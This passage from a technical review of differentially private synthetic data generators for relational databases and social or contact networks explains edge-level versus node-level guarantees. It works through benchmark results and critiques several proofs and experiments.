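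The single-table generators AIM and MST produced the tables with ε = 1 per table. As ε_rel increased, the average error on three-column cross-table marginals fell for both generators and both datasets. Alim and colleagues describe the results at ε_rel = 2, a total ε of 4 for MovieLens, as high fidelity. Errors were lowest with 10 to 15 rounds. Fewer rounds measured too few marginals, and more rounds left too little privacy budget for each measurement.

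The noise is considerable even at that budget. With 15 rounds, three marginals per round, 20% of the budget used to choose them and δ_rel = 0.00001, the noise added to each MovieLens share has a standard deviation of about 0.026, or about 265 of the 10,075 links. This standard deviation is more than twice the average share in a marginal with 100 cells.

Rounding adds less error than the paper's theory might suggest. The sampler's choices are negatively associated, which means roughly that choosing one link makes others less likely. For a single share in a synthetic MovieLens database of the same size, this keeps the standard deviation of the rounding error below about 0.01. The paper's 95% bound on that error is 0.65, which is too loose to be of much use for a number between 0 and 1.

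A matrix for all users and films has more than 23 million entries, so the algorithm updates random blocks of 1,000 users by 1,000 films. The main experiments in the 2025 preprint vary settings like these and show that a larger budget helps. They do not compare the learned links with random ones, or the method with another relational generator.

Each marginal also combines only one record from each table. The marginals can measure whether chemistry students tend to have chemistry teachers, but not directly whether two students of the same teacher resemble each other. PrivPetal can measure this kind of similarity between members of a household. The optimisation does not control how many links each row receives, so a synthetic teacher could have far more or fewer students than any real one.

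### Generating the links before the rows

Xu, Ganev and colleagues begin with the links, in the 2023 conference paper that Hazy's post announced. For customers C, accounts A and the links E between them, they split the joint distribution into three parts:

$$p(C, A, E) = p(E)\; p(C \mid E)\; p(A \mid C, E).$$

The first part is a random graph model that generates only the pattern of links. For example, it might generate a customer with three accounts, one of them shared, but no names or ages. The second part fills in the customers' rows using a node embedding, a list of numbers that summarises each node's position in the graph, so a customer's attributes can depend on how many accounts they have. The third part fills in each account's row using a fixed-length summary of all its owners' data. For larger databases, Hazy arranges the tables in an order without loops and repeats these steps along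 it.

This design can preserve how many accounts customers have, which Alim and colleagues' optimisation does not control. Xu and colleagues found that, on one real dataset, the design preserved information within and across tables better than its closest competitor.

Alim and colleagues make the generator private by training each part with an existing differentially private method and adding up the privacy budgets. The combined guarantee covers a whole customer only if each part's guarantee does. If a customer has five accounts, the graph model has to hide all five links, and the account model has to hide the customer's influence on all five rows. They note that the method has to train its table models with private gradient descent, and that generators based on marginals often produce better tables.

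### Private gradient descent on linked data

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each training example, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the network's parameters to reduce its error on that example. The private version, DP-SGD, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient g and clip it to a maximum length C, by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
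3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC.
4. Update the parameters and move on to the next batch.

If each person supplies one example, removing a person changes the sum by at most C, so the noise masks that person's contribution. Choosing batches at random strengthens the guarantee, an effect called privacy amplification by subsampling. If a person's example has a 1% chance of entering each batch, it has no influence on about 99% of the steps, and outsiders don't know which ones.

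DP-SGD can also protect a customer with many orders, as long as each order belongs to only one customer. The shop samples customers instead of orders and clips the combined gradient of each customer's orders. This does not work for friendships, because each friendship involves two customers, so the examples can't be divided into a separate set for each customer.

*Differentially Private Relational Learning with Entity-level Privacy Guarantees* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for models that predict links. Each training example consists of one real link and several false ones, and the model learns to score the real link higher. In the shop's data, an example might contain the real friendship between Customers 1 and 2 and a false one between Customers 1 and 4.

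One customer can appear in many of these examples. Removing the customer deletes every example built on one of their real friendships. In examples where they appear only in a false pair, another customer takes their place, which removes one gradient and adds another. If a batch contains p examples of the first kind and q of the second, ordinary clipping allows the gradient sum to change by up to (p + 2q)C. In the worst case, the customer appears only in a false pair in every example, and the sum can change by twice the batch size times C.

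The usual privacy amplification results do not apply either, because they assume that a batch is a simple random sample. Training programs normally draw the real links first and then build false links around them, so who appears in the false links depends on which real links the program drew.

Existing methods for training graph neural networks privately do not solve this. *Privately Learning from Graphs with Applications in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2024) explains that most of them are designed for labelling individual nodes, where each part of the training error belongs to one node. In link prediction, the error for each link belongs to both of the nodes it connects.

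### Clipping by how often an entity appears

Huang and colleagues change both the clipping and the sampling. Their algorithm first drops random links until no node has more than K. In each step, it adds each remaining link to the batch with a small probability γ. To make false links, it draws nodes from the whole graph without replacement and pairs each with one end of a real link. The draw depends only on the number of real links in the batch, and each node is a false partner in at most one example. Some of these pairs may be real links, but this is rare in a large, sparse graph.

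The algorithm then counts how many examples in the batch contain each node. If the most frequent node in an example appears in f examples, the clipped gradient is

$$\bar g = \frac{g}{\max\left(1,\; 2f\,\|g\|/C\right)},$$

so its length is at most C/(2f). A customer who appears in five examples can contribute at most C/10 to each, or C/2 in total. If the customer also appears in a false pair, the example that replaces it can add up to another C/2. Huang and colleagues conclude that removing one node changes the sum by at most C.

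That conclusion seems to leave out an indirect effect. Removing a customer also lowers the counts of their friends, so the friends' other examples get clipped less. Suppose a batch contains a customer's friendships with five people, each of whom also has one friendship with somebody else in the batch. Removing the customer raises the amount that each of those five other friendships can contribute from C/4 to C/2, an increase of 5C/4 in total. If the customer's own examples contribute in the opposite direction, removing them adds another C/2, and the sum changes by 1.75C.

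Such coincidences are rare when each batch is a tiny sample of a large graph, so the actual privacy loss may be close to the stated one. But differential privacy has to cover the worst case, so either the proof needs a correction or the method needs somewhat more noise.

The amplification result starts from the probability that a node appears in the batch at all. For a graph of n nodes, a batch with ℓ real links and k false links per real one, this is

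$$\Gamma_\ell = 1 - (1-\gamma)^K \left(1 - \frac{\ell k}{n}\right).$$

The first factor is the probability that the batch contains none of the node's K real links, and the second is the probability that the node is not drawn as a false partner. The privacy loss of a step depends on how hard it is to distinguish the noise alone from a mixture that shifts the noise by C with probability Γ. The theorem averages this loss over the possible values of ℓ, and standard accounting adds up the losses across steps.

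In one calculation, Huang and colleagues assume a million nodes, five million links, K = 5, k = 4 and γ = 0.00001. A batch then has about 50 real links, and Γ, the chance that a given node affects a batch, is about 0.00025, or roughly one in 4,000. About four-fifths of a node's appearances are as a false partner, so even a node with no links would use up privacy budget.

### Predicting citations and purchases

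The language models BERT and Llama2 were fine-tuned to predict links from the text attached to each node. Two of the graphs were citation networks, labelled China and USA, and two were networks of products that people buy together, one for sports and one for clothing. Each model was trained on one network and tested on the other of the same kind. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama2-7B ranked the true link first, with K = 5.

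| Training | China → USA | USA → China | Sports → clothing | Clothing → sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 6.1 |
| ε = 4, ordinary clipping | 9.7 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 13.9 |
| ε = 4, clipping by frequency | 15.7 | 23.7 | 32.7 | 21.2 |
| ε = 10, clipping by frequency | 18.2 | 26.2 | 34.8 | 23.0 |
| Without privacy | 32.8 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 29.2 |

At ε = 4, clipping by frequency achieved 40% to 65% of the improvement from non-private training. It beat ordinary clipping in every test, including those with BERT, although part of that lead might disappear if a corrected proof required more noise. Raising ε to 10 added only about two percentage points. The limit of five links per node may explain some of the remaining gap, since a higher limit generally improved accuracy at the same privacy budget.

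The protected entities here are papers and products. Shoppers are not nodes in the purchase networks. The stated guarantee would not cover a shopper whose unusual purchases created several links between products, because those links belong to different products.

Huang and colleagues' method trains models to predict whether two existing records are linked. It does not produce synthetic rows or tables. A generator could use a similar clipping rule, but its designers would need a new analysis of how their training examples overlap and how they sample them.

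### Diffusion and language models for whole databases

Recent neural generators for relational databases are designed mainly for realism. ClavaDDPM and RelDiff use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data in many small steps. ClavaDDPM passes information from parent to child tables through clusters of similar records, while RelDiff generates the network of foreign keys and then fills in the rows. RealTabFormer uses a language model that generates each row one value at a time.

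*Finding Connections* describes the usual design as a chain of models, one for each table, with parents before children. Histograms or clusters determine how many children each parent has and which rows belong together. In *Joint Relational Database Generation via Graph-Conditional Diffusion Models*, Ketata, Lüdke and colleagues argue that such chains compound errors from one table to the next, and propose generating the whole database jointly.

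Neither design by itself limits one customer's influence. An entity-level guarantee would require every component that uses the real data to protect all of a customer's records together. In a chain, those components include the model for each table, the histograms of child rows per parent, and any clusters. Training only the table models with DP-SGD would leave the rest unprotected, and DP-SGD that samples individual orders would give only row-level privacy. A joint model does not need a separate privacy budget for each table, but training it on a graph where customers share links raises the problem of overlapping examples.

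Some newer work combines privacy with groups of related records. AlphaGalileo's *Learning Prior Distribution Behind Relational Tables* (2026) reports on a generator by Yaoyu Zhu's team that trains adversarial networks on groups of rows and extends earlier private versions of such networks. Its example groups rows by market and product. Even a guarantee that covered a whole group of that kind might not cover a person, whose purchases could fall into many groups.

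It is unclear whether any diffusion or language-model generator from 2025 or 2026 for relational data has an entity-level guarantee. Anyone who plans to release the output of such a generator should assume the generator has no such guarantee until its developers state its ε, δ and unit of privacy, and explain how training enforces them for every component.

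## Generating synthetic graphs under edge-level and node-level privacy

A network such as the shop's friendships has no columns from which to build marginals, so a graph generator measures the network's shape instead. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PGB*, reviewed 16 private graph generators and fitted them all into one pattern:

1. Summarise the real graph in a few statistics, such as how many friends each person has.
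2. Add noise to those statistics.
3. Build a graph that matches the noisy statistics. This is post-processing, so it uses no further privacy budget.

A detailed summary preserves more of the network but needs more noise. Li, Purcell and colleagues (2021) add in *Private Graph Data Release* that protecting answers to a known set of questions generally takes much less noise than protecting answers to every question an analyst could ask of a synthetic graph.

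Of the 16 generators, eight provide edge-level privacy with a trusted curator who holds the real graph, and six provide edge-level privacy without one. Only two provide node-level privacy.

### Noise on every possible edge

TmF, short for top-m filter, starts from the most detailed summary of a graph, the adjacency matrix, which has one cell for each pair of people, with a 1 if they are friends and a 0 if they are not. TmF counts the edges and adds Laplace noise to get a target, m. It then adds Laplace noise to every cell and keeps the m cells with the highest values as the edges of the synthetic graph.

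Adding or removing one friendship changes one cell by 1, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough for the whole matrix. For the shop's four customers, with ε = 1 for the cells and a target that rounds to three edges, one run might look like this:

| Pair | Real value | Noise | Noisy value | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.2 | No |
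| 2 and 3 | 0 | +1.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |

Two of the three real friendships survive here, but the method does far worse on a large, sparse network. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers and 50,000 friendships. There are then about 50 million pairs, and 999 in every 1,000 of them are not friends. With so many empty cells, thousands receive very large noise by chance and displace real friendships. If N₀ is the number of empty cells and the cut-off lies above 1, the expected share of real edges that TmF keeps is

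$$\frac{m\,e^{\varepsilon}}{N_0 + m\,e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

At ε = 1 this comes to 0.27%, or about 136 of the 50,000 friendships. The rest of the synthetic graph is random. The share rises to 13% at ε = 5. At ε = 10 the cut-off falls below 1, and a similar calculation gives 89%.

TmF is accurate at ε = 10 because it publishes most of the real friendships. Differential privacy allows this at such a large ε, but few customers would consider the result private.

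### Degrees, trees and communities

Other generators use shorter summaries. DGG, the simplest in the benchmark, adds noise to each person's degree (their number of edges) and builds a graph in which people with similar degrees form clusters. Adding or removing one friendship changes two degrees by 1 each, so the noise has scale 2/ε regardless of the network's size, but the degrees don't show who is friends with whom.

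The dK models add detail in stages. The 1K model counts how many people have each degree, and the 2K model counts how many edges join people of each pair of degrees. In the shop's network, Customers 1 and 3 have two friends each, and Customers 2 and 4 have one each. The 2K table therefore has two edges that join a degree-1 customer to a degree-2 customer, and one edge that joins the two degree-2 customers.

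If Customers 1 and 3 stop being friends, everyone has one friend, and both remaining edges move to the cell for degrees 1 and 1. The three cells change by 2, 1 and 2, for a total of 5. In a graph with maximum degree D, removing one edge can change the table by up to 4D − 3, because every other edge of the two people moves to a different cell.

DP-dK, the private version, reduces the noise by using a smooth bound on the actual graph's sensitivity, but Liu and colleagues judge that the 2K version still needs an unreasonably large ε of 100 or more. On one graph in the original experiments, the 2K version beat the 1K version only when ε was above 20.

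PrivHRG arranges people in a tree. Suppose the tree first separates Customers 1 and 2 from Customers 3 and 4, then splits each pair. Of the four possible friendships across the first split, one exists, so the tree stores a probability of 1/4 at that split. Both lower splits get a probability of 1. Exactly one split separates any two customers, so adding or removing a friendship changes only one split's count, by 1. The generator privately samples a tree that fits the graph, adds noise to the counts, and connects each synthetic pair with the probability at the split that separates them.

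PrivGraph coarsely divides the network into communities, which are groups with many internal friendships, and refines the division with the exponential mechanism. It then measures people's degrees within their own community and the number of edges between communities. In the synthetic graph, two people's chance of being friends grows with the product of their target degrees. If the noise puts people in the wrong communities, PrivGraph takes the later measurements on the wrong groups.

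The benchmark also includes PrivSKG, which fits a very small set of probabilities and expands them into a matrix for the whole network by repeated multiplication. Fitting so few probabilities requires few measurements, but it also limits how well the method can describe an unusual graph.

### Graphs with information about people

The shop might want the synthetic network to preserve the tendency of friends to live in the same city. Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode designed AGM-DP for this purpose in 2016. It measures how common each combination of attributes is, how many edges join each pair of combinations, and the network's degrees and triangles (sets of three people who are all friends). It then generates people with attributes and accepts or rejects proposed edges so that the mix of friendships matches the measured one.

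In the small shop, one friendship joins two Leeds customers and two join Leeds to York. In AGM-DP, neighbouring graphs can differ in one edge or in one person's attributes. If Customer 1 moved to York, both of that customer's friendships would change category, and if someone with 500 friends moved, 500 friendships would. AGM-DP therefore has to limit degrees even though it protects only one friendship at a time.

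Only three of the 16 generators handle attributes of people. None handles attributes of edges, so a bank could not use any of them to reproduce the amounts and dates of transfers.

### The PGB benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared six of these generators, all under edge-level privacy and without attributes. They used six real graphs, with 2,600 to 22,687 nodes, and two artificial ones. They ran each generator ten times on each graph at six values of ε between 0.1 and 10 and measured 15 properties, such as the number of triangles and the longest distance between two nodes, for a total of 43,200 experiments.

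For each ε, the table shows how often each generator reproduced a property best, out of 90 comparisons (15 properties on each of six real graphs). If several generators tie, each is counted as best.

| Generator | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TmF | 25 | 23 | 45 |
| DGG | 27 | 22 | 16 |
| DP-dK | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| PrivSKG | 12 | 16 | 7 |
| PrivGraph | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| PrivHRG | 9 | 7 | 5 |

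Liu and colleagues conclude that no generator is best everywhere but call TmF the most reliable. That seems too generous, because TmF clearly leads on the real graphs only at ε = 10, where it copies most of the edges. On a collaboration network of 12,008 researchers, for example, the calculation above suggests that TmF keeps about 20% of the edges at ε = 5 and 92% at ε = 10, and its wins on that network rose from 4 to 9 between those two settings.

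TmF also won 11 to 14 of the 15 comparisons at each ε on an artificial graph with completely random edges. At small ε, TmF produces an almost random graph with roughly the right number of edges, so it was almost certain to do well on this graph.

The results for single properties are more useful for choosing a generator. DP-dK usually reproduced the degree distribution best, and DGG had low errors for the longest distance between nodes. DP-dK and PrivSKG recovered communities best on most graphs, while PrivHRG was worst at this on every graph. PrivGraph did well on a network of Wikipedia votes at ε = 2 and ε = 5, but noise in its communities worsened its results at ε = 0.5 and below. PrivSKG took about 13 hours on the random graph, whereas DGG took under two seconds.

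Counting wins ignores how large each win is, so a generator that is a close second on every property scores zero. The comparison also uses a δ of 0.01 for DP-dK and PrivSKG and a δ of zero for the other four generators. The smallest graph has 3,300 edges, so even there 0.01 is 33 times the usual limit of one over the number of protected units. An algorithm that published each real edge with 1% probability and did nothing else would satisfy this guarantee.

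### Friend lists that never leave the phone

When there is no trusted curator, for example because each person's contacts are stored only on their own phone, local differential privacy lets each phone add noise before it sends anything. *LDPGraph* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of this kind.

The basic tool is randomised response. For each possible friend, the phone reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise, so at ε = 0.4 about 40% of its reports are false. In the shop with 50,000 friendships, the combined reports would show about 20 million, too many to use directly as a synthetic graph. Reporting only the number of friends needs little noise but omits whether those friends know each other.

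LDPGraph tries to recover that missing information in two rounds, with a fifth of the budget for degrees and two-fifths each for friend lists and triangles:

1. Each phone reports a noisy degree and a randomised friend list. To avoid asking about each pair twice, only one of the two phones reports on it.
2. The server combines the lists into a noisy network and sends it back, together with a limit θ on how many friends each phone may use.
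3. Each phone picks at most θ of its real friends and counts how many pairs of them are friends in the noisy network. It adds Laplace noise, corrects for the lies and reports the result.
4. The server adjusts impossible answers. Someone with d friends can belong to at most d(d − 1)/2 triangles.
5. The server groups people with similar triangle counts, adds random edges within groups to create triangles, then adds edges between groups to match the degrees.

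The correction in step 3 is

$$\tilde t = \frac{t' - p\,s}{1 - 2p},$$

where t′ is the number of triangles the phone sees, s is the number of pairs among its chosen friends and p is the chance of a lie. Suppose the total ε is 1 and a customer has ten friends, who form 45 pairs, 12 of them real friendships. The phone would see about 20.4 on average, and the formula turns this back into 12.

The correction also magnifies the noise about fivefold, because 1 − 2p is only 0.197. With θ = 10, the Laplace noise has scale 10/0.4 = 25 before the correction and about 127 afterwards, while a customer's triangle count cannot exceed 45. At ε = 1, one customer's noisy count is therefore almost entirely noise, although averaging over a group of customers removes some of it.

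The noise matters less in denser networks. A person with 44 friends, the average in the Facebook network used in the experiments, has roughly 950 pairs of friends, while the noise is about 560. This may help explain why LDPGraph did particularly well on that network. At ε = 1, its error was 65% lower than the best baseline's for modularity, a measure of community structure, and 80% lower for transitivity, the share of connected triples that form triangles.

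The experiments covered four networks, the largest with 81,306 people, at ε from 0.5 to 3. LDPGraph beat three other local methods in most settings. On the largest network at small ε, the method that collects only degrees did slightly better on measures of individual nodes. None of the baselines was a generator with a trusted curator, so the results don't show how much accuracy the local model loses by comparison.

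The stated ε protects one entry in one person's friend list. But a friendship appears in two lists, and both people report a degree and a triangle count that depend on it. Basic composition bounds the privacy loss for a friendship at 1.6ε: 2 × 0.2ε for the degrees, 0.4ε for the single randomised entry and 2 × 0.4ε for the triangle counts. An ε of 1 per list therefore gives a friendship a guarantee of 1.6, and the guarantee for all of a person's friendships together is weaker still.

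Sending the noisy network back to every phone may also be impractical. Dong and colleagues estimate that the amount of data grows with the number of real friendships, because phones need only the entries that show a friendship. But at this budget, about 40% of all entries in the noisy network show one.

### How much one person can change

The sensitivity of two basic counts shows why node-level privacy is difficult. In the table, n is the number of people, including the one missing from the neighbouring graph, and D is a cap on everyone's degree.

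| Statistic | Edge-level | Node-level | Edge-level with cap | Node-level with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1 | n − 1 | 1 | D |
| Triangles | n − 2 | (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 | D − 1 | D(D − 1)/2 |

In a social network of n people, adding a friendship creates one triangle for each friend the two people share, so it can add up to n − 2 triangles. Adding a person who befriends everyone can create up to n(n − 1)/2 triangles, one for each existing friendship.

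In a friendship graph of 10,000 customers, the node-level sensitivity is 9,999 for the edge count and almost 50 million for the triangle count. Capping each customer at 50 friendships reduces these sensitivities to 50 and 1,225. At ε = 1, a count of 50,000 friendships would then have noise of scale 50 instead of 9,999, so capping makes counts usable under node-level privacy if few customers exceed the cap.

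The capped figures hold for graphs that already respect the cap, so a real network must first be projected. With the ordered procedure of Day, Li and Lyu, the figure for edges still holds after projection. The figure for triangles may not, because an added node can cause other edges to be replaced, and each replaced edge can remove up to D − 1 triangles. The linear programs of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the triangles directly.

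### Checking who counts as a neighbour

Reviews disagree about which generators offer node-level privacy. Hod, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Modeling of Disease Transmission within Human Contact Networks*, list PrivHRG as a node-level method, but Liu and colleagues list it as edge-level, as do Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *PrivDPR*.

PrivHRG is an edge-level method because it adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1 in one count, whereas removing a person with 200 friends changes the counts by 200 in total. A hospital that assumed it provided node-level privacy would badly overestimate how well its patients were protected.

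The overview table in Li and colleagues' survey separates edge-level from node-level methods for releasing statistics, but sorts generators of whole graphs by technique rather than by privacy level.

### Fitting a block model

Borgs, Chayes and Smith published one of the earliest node-level results for whole-graph models in 2015. They fit a stochastic block model, which divides people into groups and gives each pair of groups a probability that their members are linked. If the shop used cities as groups, the probabilities would be 1 within Leeds, 1/2 between Leeds and York, and 0 within York. Their method does not require the groups to be specified in advance.

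The method first estimates the network's density with Laplace noise and uses the estimate to set a degree cap. It then scores each possible table of probabilities by how closely it matches the real adjacency matrix under the best assignment of people to groups. The exponential mechanism picks a table at random, strongly favoring high scores. The method extends the scores from graphs under the cap to all graphs in a way that limits how much one person can change them.

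Neighbouring graphs differ by adding or removing one person and all their edges, and δ is zero, so the guarantee is pure node-level differential privacy. The output contains only the table of probabilities, because publishing each person's group would reveal too much. Anyone can generate networks from this table.

Borgs, Chayes and Smith prove that the estimate converges to the true model, a graphon, as the network grows. A graphon is a function that gives the probability of a link between any two types of people, and it can have infinitely many types. The theorem requires a bounded graphon and an average degree that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of people. It holds for any fixed ε.

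The algorithm has to search for the best assignment of customers to groups. Even with two groups, 10,000 customers allow 2^10,000 assignments, so the algorithm is not practical for networks of this size, though the paper shows that accurate node-level estimation is possible in principle.

### Synthetic contact networks for disease models

Hod and colleagues avoid that search by using known groups, such as age bands. They want to let epidemiologists simulate infections on a synthetic network when the real one records sexual contacts or drug use. Their pipeline measures statistics with node-level privacy, fits a model, generates networks and simulates a disease on them.

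They try two models. One is a block model that uses only the number of links between age groups. The other, an exponential random graph model (ERGM), also uses the number of people with several partners and the number of links within and across age and racial groups.

For each number, the algorithm keeps only the relevant links, caps everyone's degree at D, counts the links that remain, and adds Laplace noise. The cap reduces the most that one person can change the number of links between two groups from n − 1 to D. All the counts share one privacy budget. With five age groups, for example, the block model needs 15 counts, so at ε = 1 and D = 3 each would have noise of scale 45.

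Their definition of neighbours is the right one, since neighbouring graphs differ by one person and all that person's links. The sensitivity proof has a gap because it compares only graphs that already satisfy the cap, but Day, Li and Lyu's procedure fills this gap. Selecting the relevant links before capping makes each statistic a simple count of edges or degrees, for which that procedure is stable.

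A more serious doubt concerns the printed algorithm, which keeps a link if both people have at most D links in the uncapped graph. The stable procedure instead counts only the links kept so far. As printed, the test removes every link of anyone over the limit, which is as unstable as deleting well-connected people. This is probably a slip in notation, since Hod and colleagues say they chose Day, Li and Lyu's procedure for its stability. But anyone who implemented the printed version would lose the guarantee.

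They also treat each person's group as public, which makes the exact size of each group public too. In a study of sexual contacts, the fact that someone took part may itself be sensitive. Adding noise to the group sizes would reduce accuracy only slightly, since adding or removing one person changes a group's size by only 1.

The experiments start from an artificial network of 10,000 men who have sex with men, based on survey data from Atlanta. Hod and colleagues used ε from 0.5 to 10 and caps from 2 to 5. For each setting, they made five private releases, generated 40 networks from each, and ran ten simulations per network, with and without a programme of testing and treatment. The simulated infection loosely resembled gonorrhoea, with a stable prevalence of about 12% in one scenario and 2% in the other.

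Privacy rarely biased prevalence or the estimated effect of treatment, and the few exceptions occurred at ε of 1 or less. Choosing too simple a model mattered more. Even without privacy, the block model's ratio of prevalence with treatment to prevalence without it was off by up to 0.06.

Hod and colleagues also conclude that privacy adds less random variation than the other steps. At ε = 1 and D = 3, the private release caused this share of the variance in prevalence:

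| Model | Prevalence about 12% | Prevalence about 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Block model | 25% | 9% |
| ERGM | 26% | 54% |

The ERGM at low prevalence is an important exception to their conclusion. The published sums of squares imply that average prevalence varied between releases with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, which is large when the true figure is near 2%. Analysts have only one release, so they cannot reduce this error or see how it affects their results, even by averaging over more networks and simulations. The estimate of the error's size is rough because there were only five releases per setting.

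The test network was easy to protect because nobody in it had more than three partners, so a cap of D = 3 removed nothing. A real contact network may include a few people with dozens of partners, and these people can matter most for the spread of a disease. The curator would then have to cut many of their links or add much more noise.

### PrivDPR and the number of layers

*PrivDPR* gives each person a list of 128 numbers and trains a neural network to predict from them the person's score under PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. It then generates edges between people whose numbers are similar. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the gradients that update the numbers, since the synthetic graph depends only on those numbers.

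Neighbouring graphs have the same number of people and differ only in one person and that person's edges. This definition gives node-level privacy under the replacement convention. The proof correctly assumes that one person could affect every gradient in a batch, and it limits each gradient rather than the person's influence.

To do so, it scales the weights in every layer so that each layer shrinks the gradient by at least a factor s. With L + 1 layers of weights, a batch of B examples has a gradient sum no longer than

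$$B\,M\,s^{-(L+1)},$$

where M is a constant that grows with the number of people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding layers overcomes high sensitivity. For a citation network of 3,327 papers, B = 128 and s = 5, they calculate that L = 7 brings the bound below 5.

The formula bounds the length of one gradient sum, but replacing a person can turn that sum into one of equal length in the opposite direction. The change can therefore be twice as large as the proof assumes, so a stated ε of 3.2 would become 6.4.

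More importantly, extra layers shrink the useful gradient along with the noise. Learning depends on the ratio between them, which does not change with the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues split ε evenly over all training steps. For Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, their settings give 845 steps. At ε = 3.2 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation about 1,600 times the maximum length of the whole gradient sum. At ε = 0.1, it is about 51,000 times that length. With so much noise, the generator should learn almost nothing about the real graph.

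The results mostly fit this calculation. Zhang and colleagues tested how often PrivDPR ranks a real link above an unlinked pair, where guessing gives 50%. Across five networks, it scored 50% to 51% at ε = 0.1 and 55% to 60% at ε = 3.2. It beat every baseline, including two that offer only edge-level privacy, but no baseline exceeded 52%. On the four networks where they tested triangle counts, PrivDPR's error at ε = 3.2 was 96% to 99%.

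The scores at ε = 3.2 are still higher than one would expect from so much noise, so it is worth checking whether the code adds as much as the paper describes. Zhang and colleagues also report that PrivDPR often matches its non-private version on measures of graph structure, even at ε = 0.1. They credit the design, but a generator that learned little from the real graph even without noise would produce the same result.

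## How much accuracy the stronger guarantees cost

Moving from row-level to entity-level privacy reduces accuracy in three ways: the noise grows, truncation biases counts downwards, and some statistics would use too much of the privacy budget to measure. A data owner can trade one loss for another. Lowering the contribution bound τ reduces noise but increases bias, and measuring fewer marginals leaves more of the budget for each.

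### How many more customers the shop would need

Suppose the shop has n customers with r orders each on average, and it counts the orders that meet some condition, a share p of the total. The true count is nrp. At row level, the Laplace noise has an average size of 1/ε. At customer level it has an average size of τ/ε. If n′ customers give the second count the same relative error as the first, then

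$$\frac{1/\varepsilon}{n\,r\,p} = \frac{\tau/\varepsilon}{n'\,r\,p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n' = \tau n.$$

The share p cancels, so the result applies to the total and to any cell of a marginal. It also holds for Gaussian noise.

The shop has 10,000 customers, 58,000 orders and at most 40 orders per customer. The table gives the average error at ε = 0.5 as a share of the true count, assuming that orders are spread evenly over the cells.

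| Statistic | Row level, 10,000 customers | Customer level, 10,000 customers | Customer level, 400,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 0.003% | 0.14% | 0.003% |
| One cell of a 100-cell marginal | 0.34% | 14% | 0.34% |
| One cell of a 10,000-cell marginal | 34% | 1,400% | 34% |

For the total, the extra noise hardly matters. If the shop treats its customers as a sample from a wider population, chance alone would move the total by about 785 orders, while the noise averages 80. For the largest marginal, the noise is 14 times the average count, so the result is unusable.

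A generator would normally skip that marginal. PrivPetal, for instance, considers many of its marginals only if the average cell count is at least six times the typical noise. With 40 times as much noise, such a rule allows a fortieth as many cells. If the shop keeps the noise at its row-level size instead, the number of marginals it can measure shrinks even faster. The privacy loss of a Gaussian measurement grows with the square of its sensitivity, so a budget that covers 1,600 marginals at row level covers one at customer level.

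With PrivPetal's normalisation, the shop would need only about r times as many customers, which is 5.8 times instead of 40. It would need some more on top of that because PrivPetal splits its marginals by group size.

More customers do not reduce truncation bias as a share of the count, so a growing shop should raise τ over time.

### One number under two definitions

Cai and colleagues compare two definitions directly in an appendix to *PrivPetal*, using the Instacart grocery data. In their example, an attacker knows that Alice has placed more orders than any other user and wants to know how many. Each user can have at most 100 orders. The data owner publishes the largest number of orders placed by any user, with Gaussian noise added.

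The maximum changes by at most 1 if neighbouring databases differ in one row, but it can change by 100 if they differ in one user and all that user's orders, since everyone else might have no orders. The noise is therefore 100 times as large in the second case at every ε. The attacker's 95% confidence interval is 2 × 1.96 standard deviations of the noise wide.

Cai and colleagues give widths of 5.33 and 533 at ε = 3.2. These figures imply a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one over the number of users, and the same formula then gives the other rows of this table:

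| ε | Width if neighbours differ in one row | Width if they differ in one user and all their orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67 | 6,700 |
| 0.4 | 35 | 3,500 |
| 0.8 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 1.6 | 9.9 | 990 |
| 3.2 | 5.3 | 533 |

Alice has between 0 and 100 orders, so the attacker learns almost nothing from an interval 533 wide. With the one-row definition at the same ε, the attacker learns her number of orders to within three. Even at ε = 0.2, the attacker could usually tell 90 orders from 10.

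An honest analyst who wants the maximum gets the same useless answer as the attacker, but the maximum is a fact about one person. The total number of orders also has a sensitivity of 100 at user level, so it would get the same noise, with a standard deviation of about 136. On 3,000,000 orders, that is an error of about 0.005%. The stronger definition makes the figure about Alice useless and leaves the figure about everybody nearly intact, as it should.

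The comparison is limited because the widths come from the noise formula rather than an attack on synthetic data, and a generator would not normally publish a maximum. Cai and colleagues also chose a statistic for which the two definitions differ as much as possible.

Few experiments seem to change only the unit of privacy while keeping the task and ε fixed. The PGB benchmark of graph generators covered only edge-level privacy. PrivDPR's tests compared a node-level generator with edge-level baselines, but the algorithms differed as well as the guarantees. Hod and colleagues ran their disease simulations only with node-level privacy. They concluded that existing methods were accurate enough despite the stricter requirement, though nobody in their test network had more than three partners.

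A fair experiment would also need a generator designed for each guarantee, rather than one generator run at two noise levels. Kotsogiannis and colleagues observe that hiding a person and hiding a household require different algorithms if each is to be as accurate as possible. Just adding more noise to a row-level generator would probably overstate the accuracy lost to entity-level privacy.

### Error bounds for joined tables

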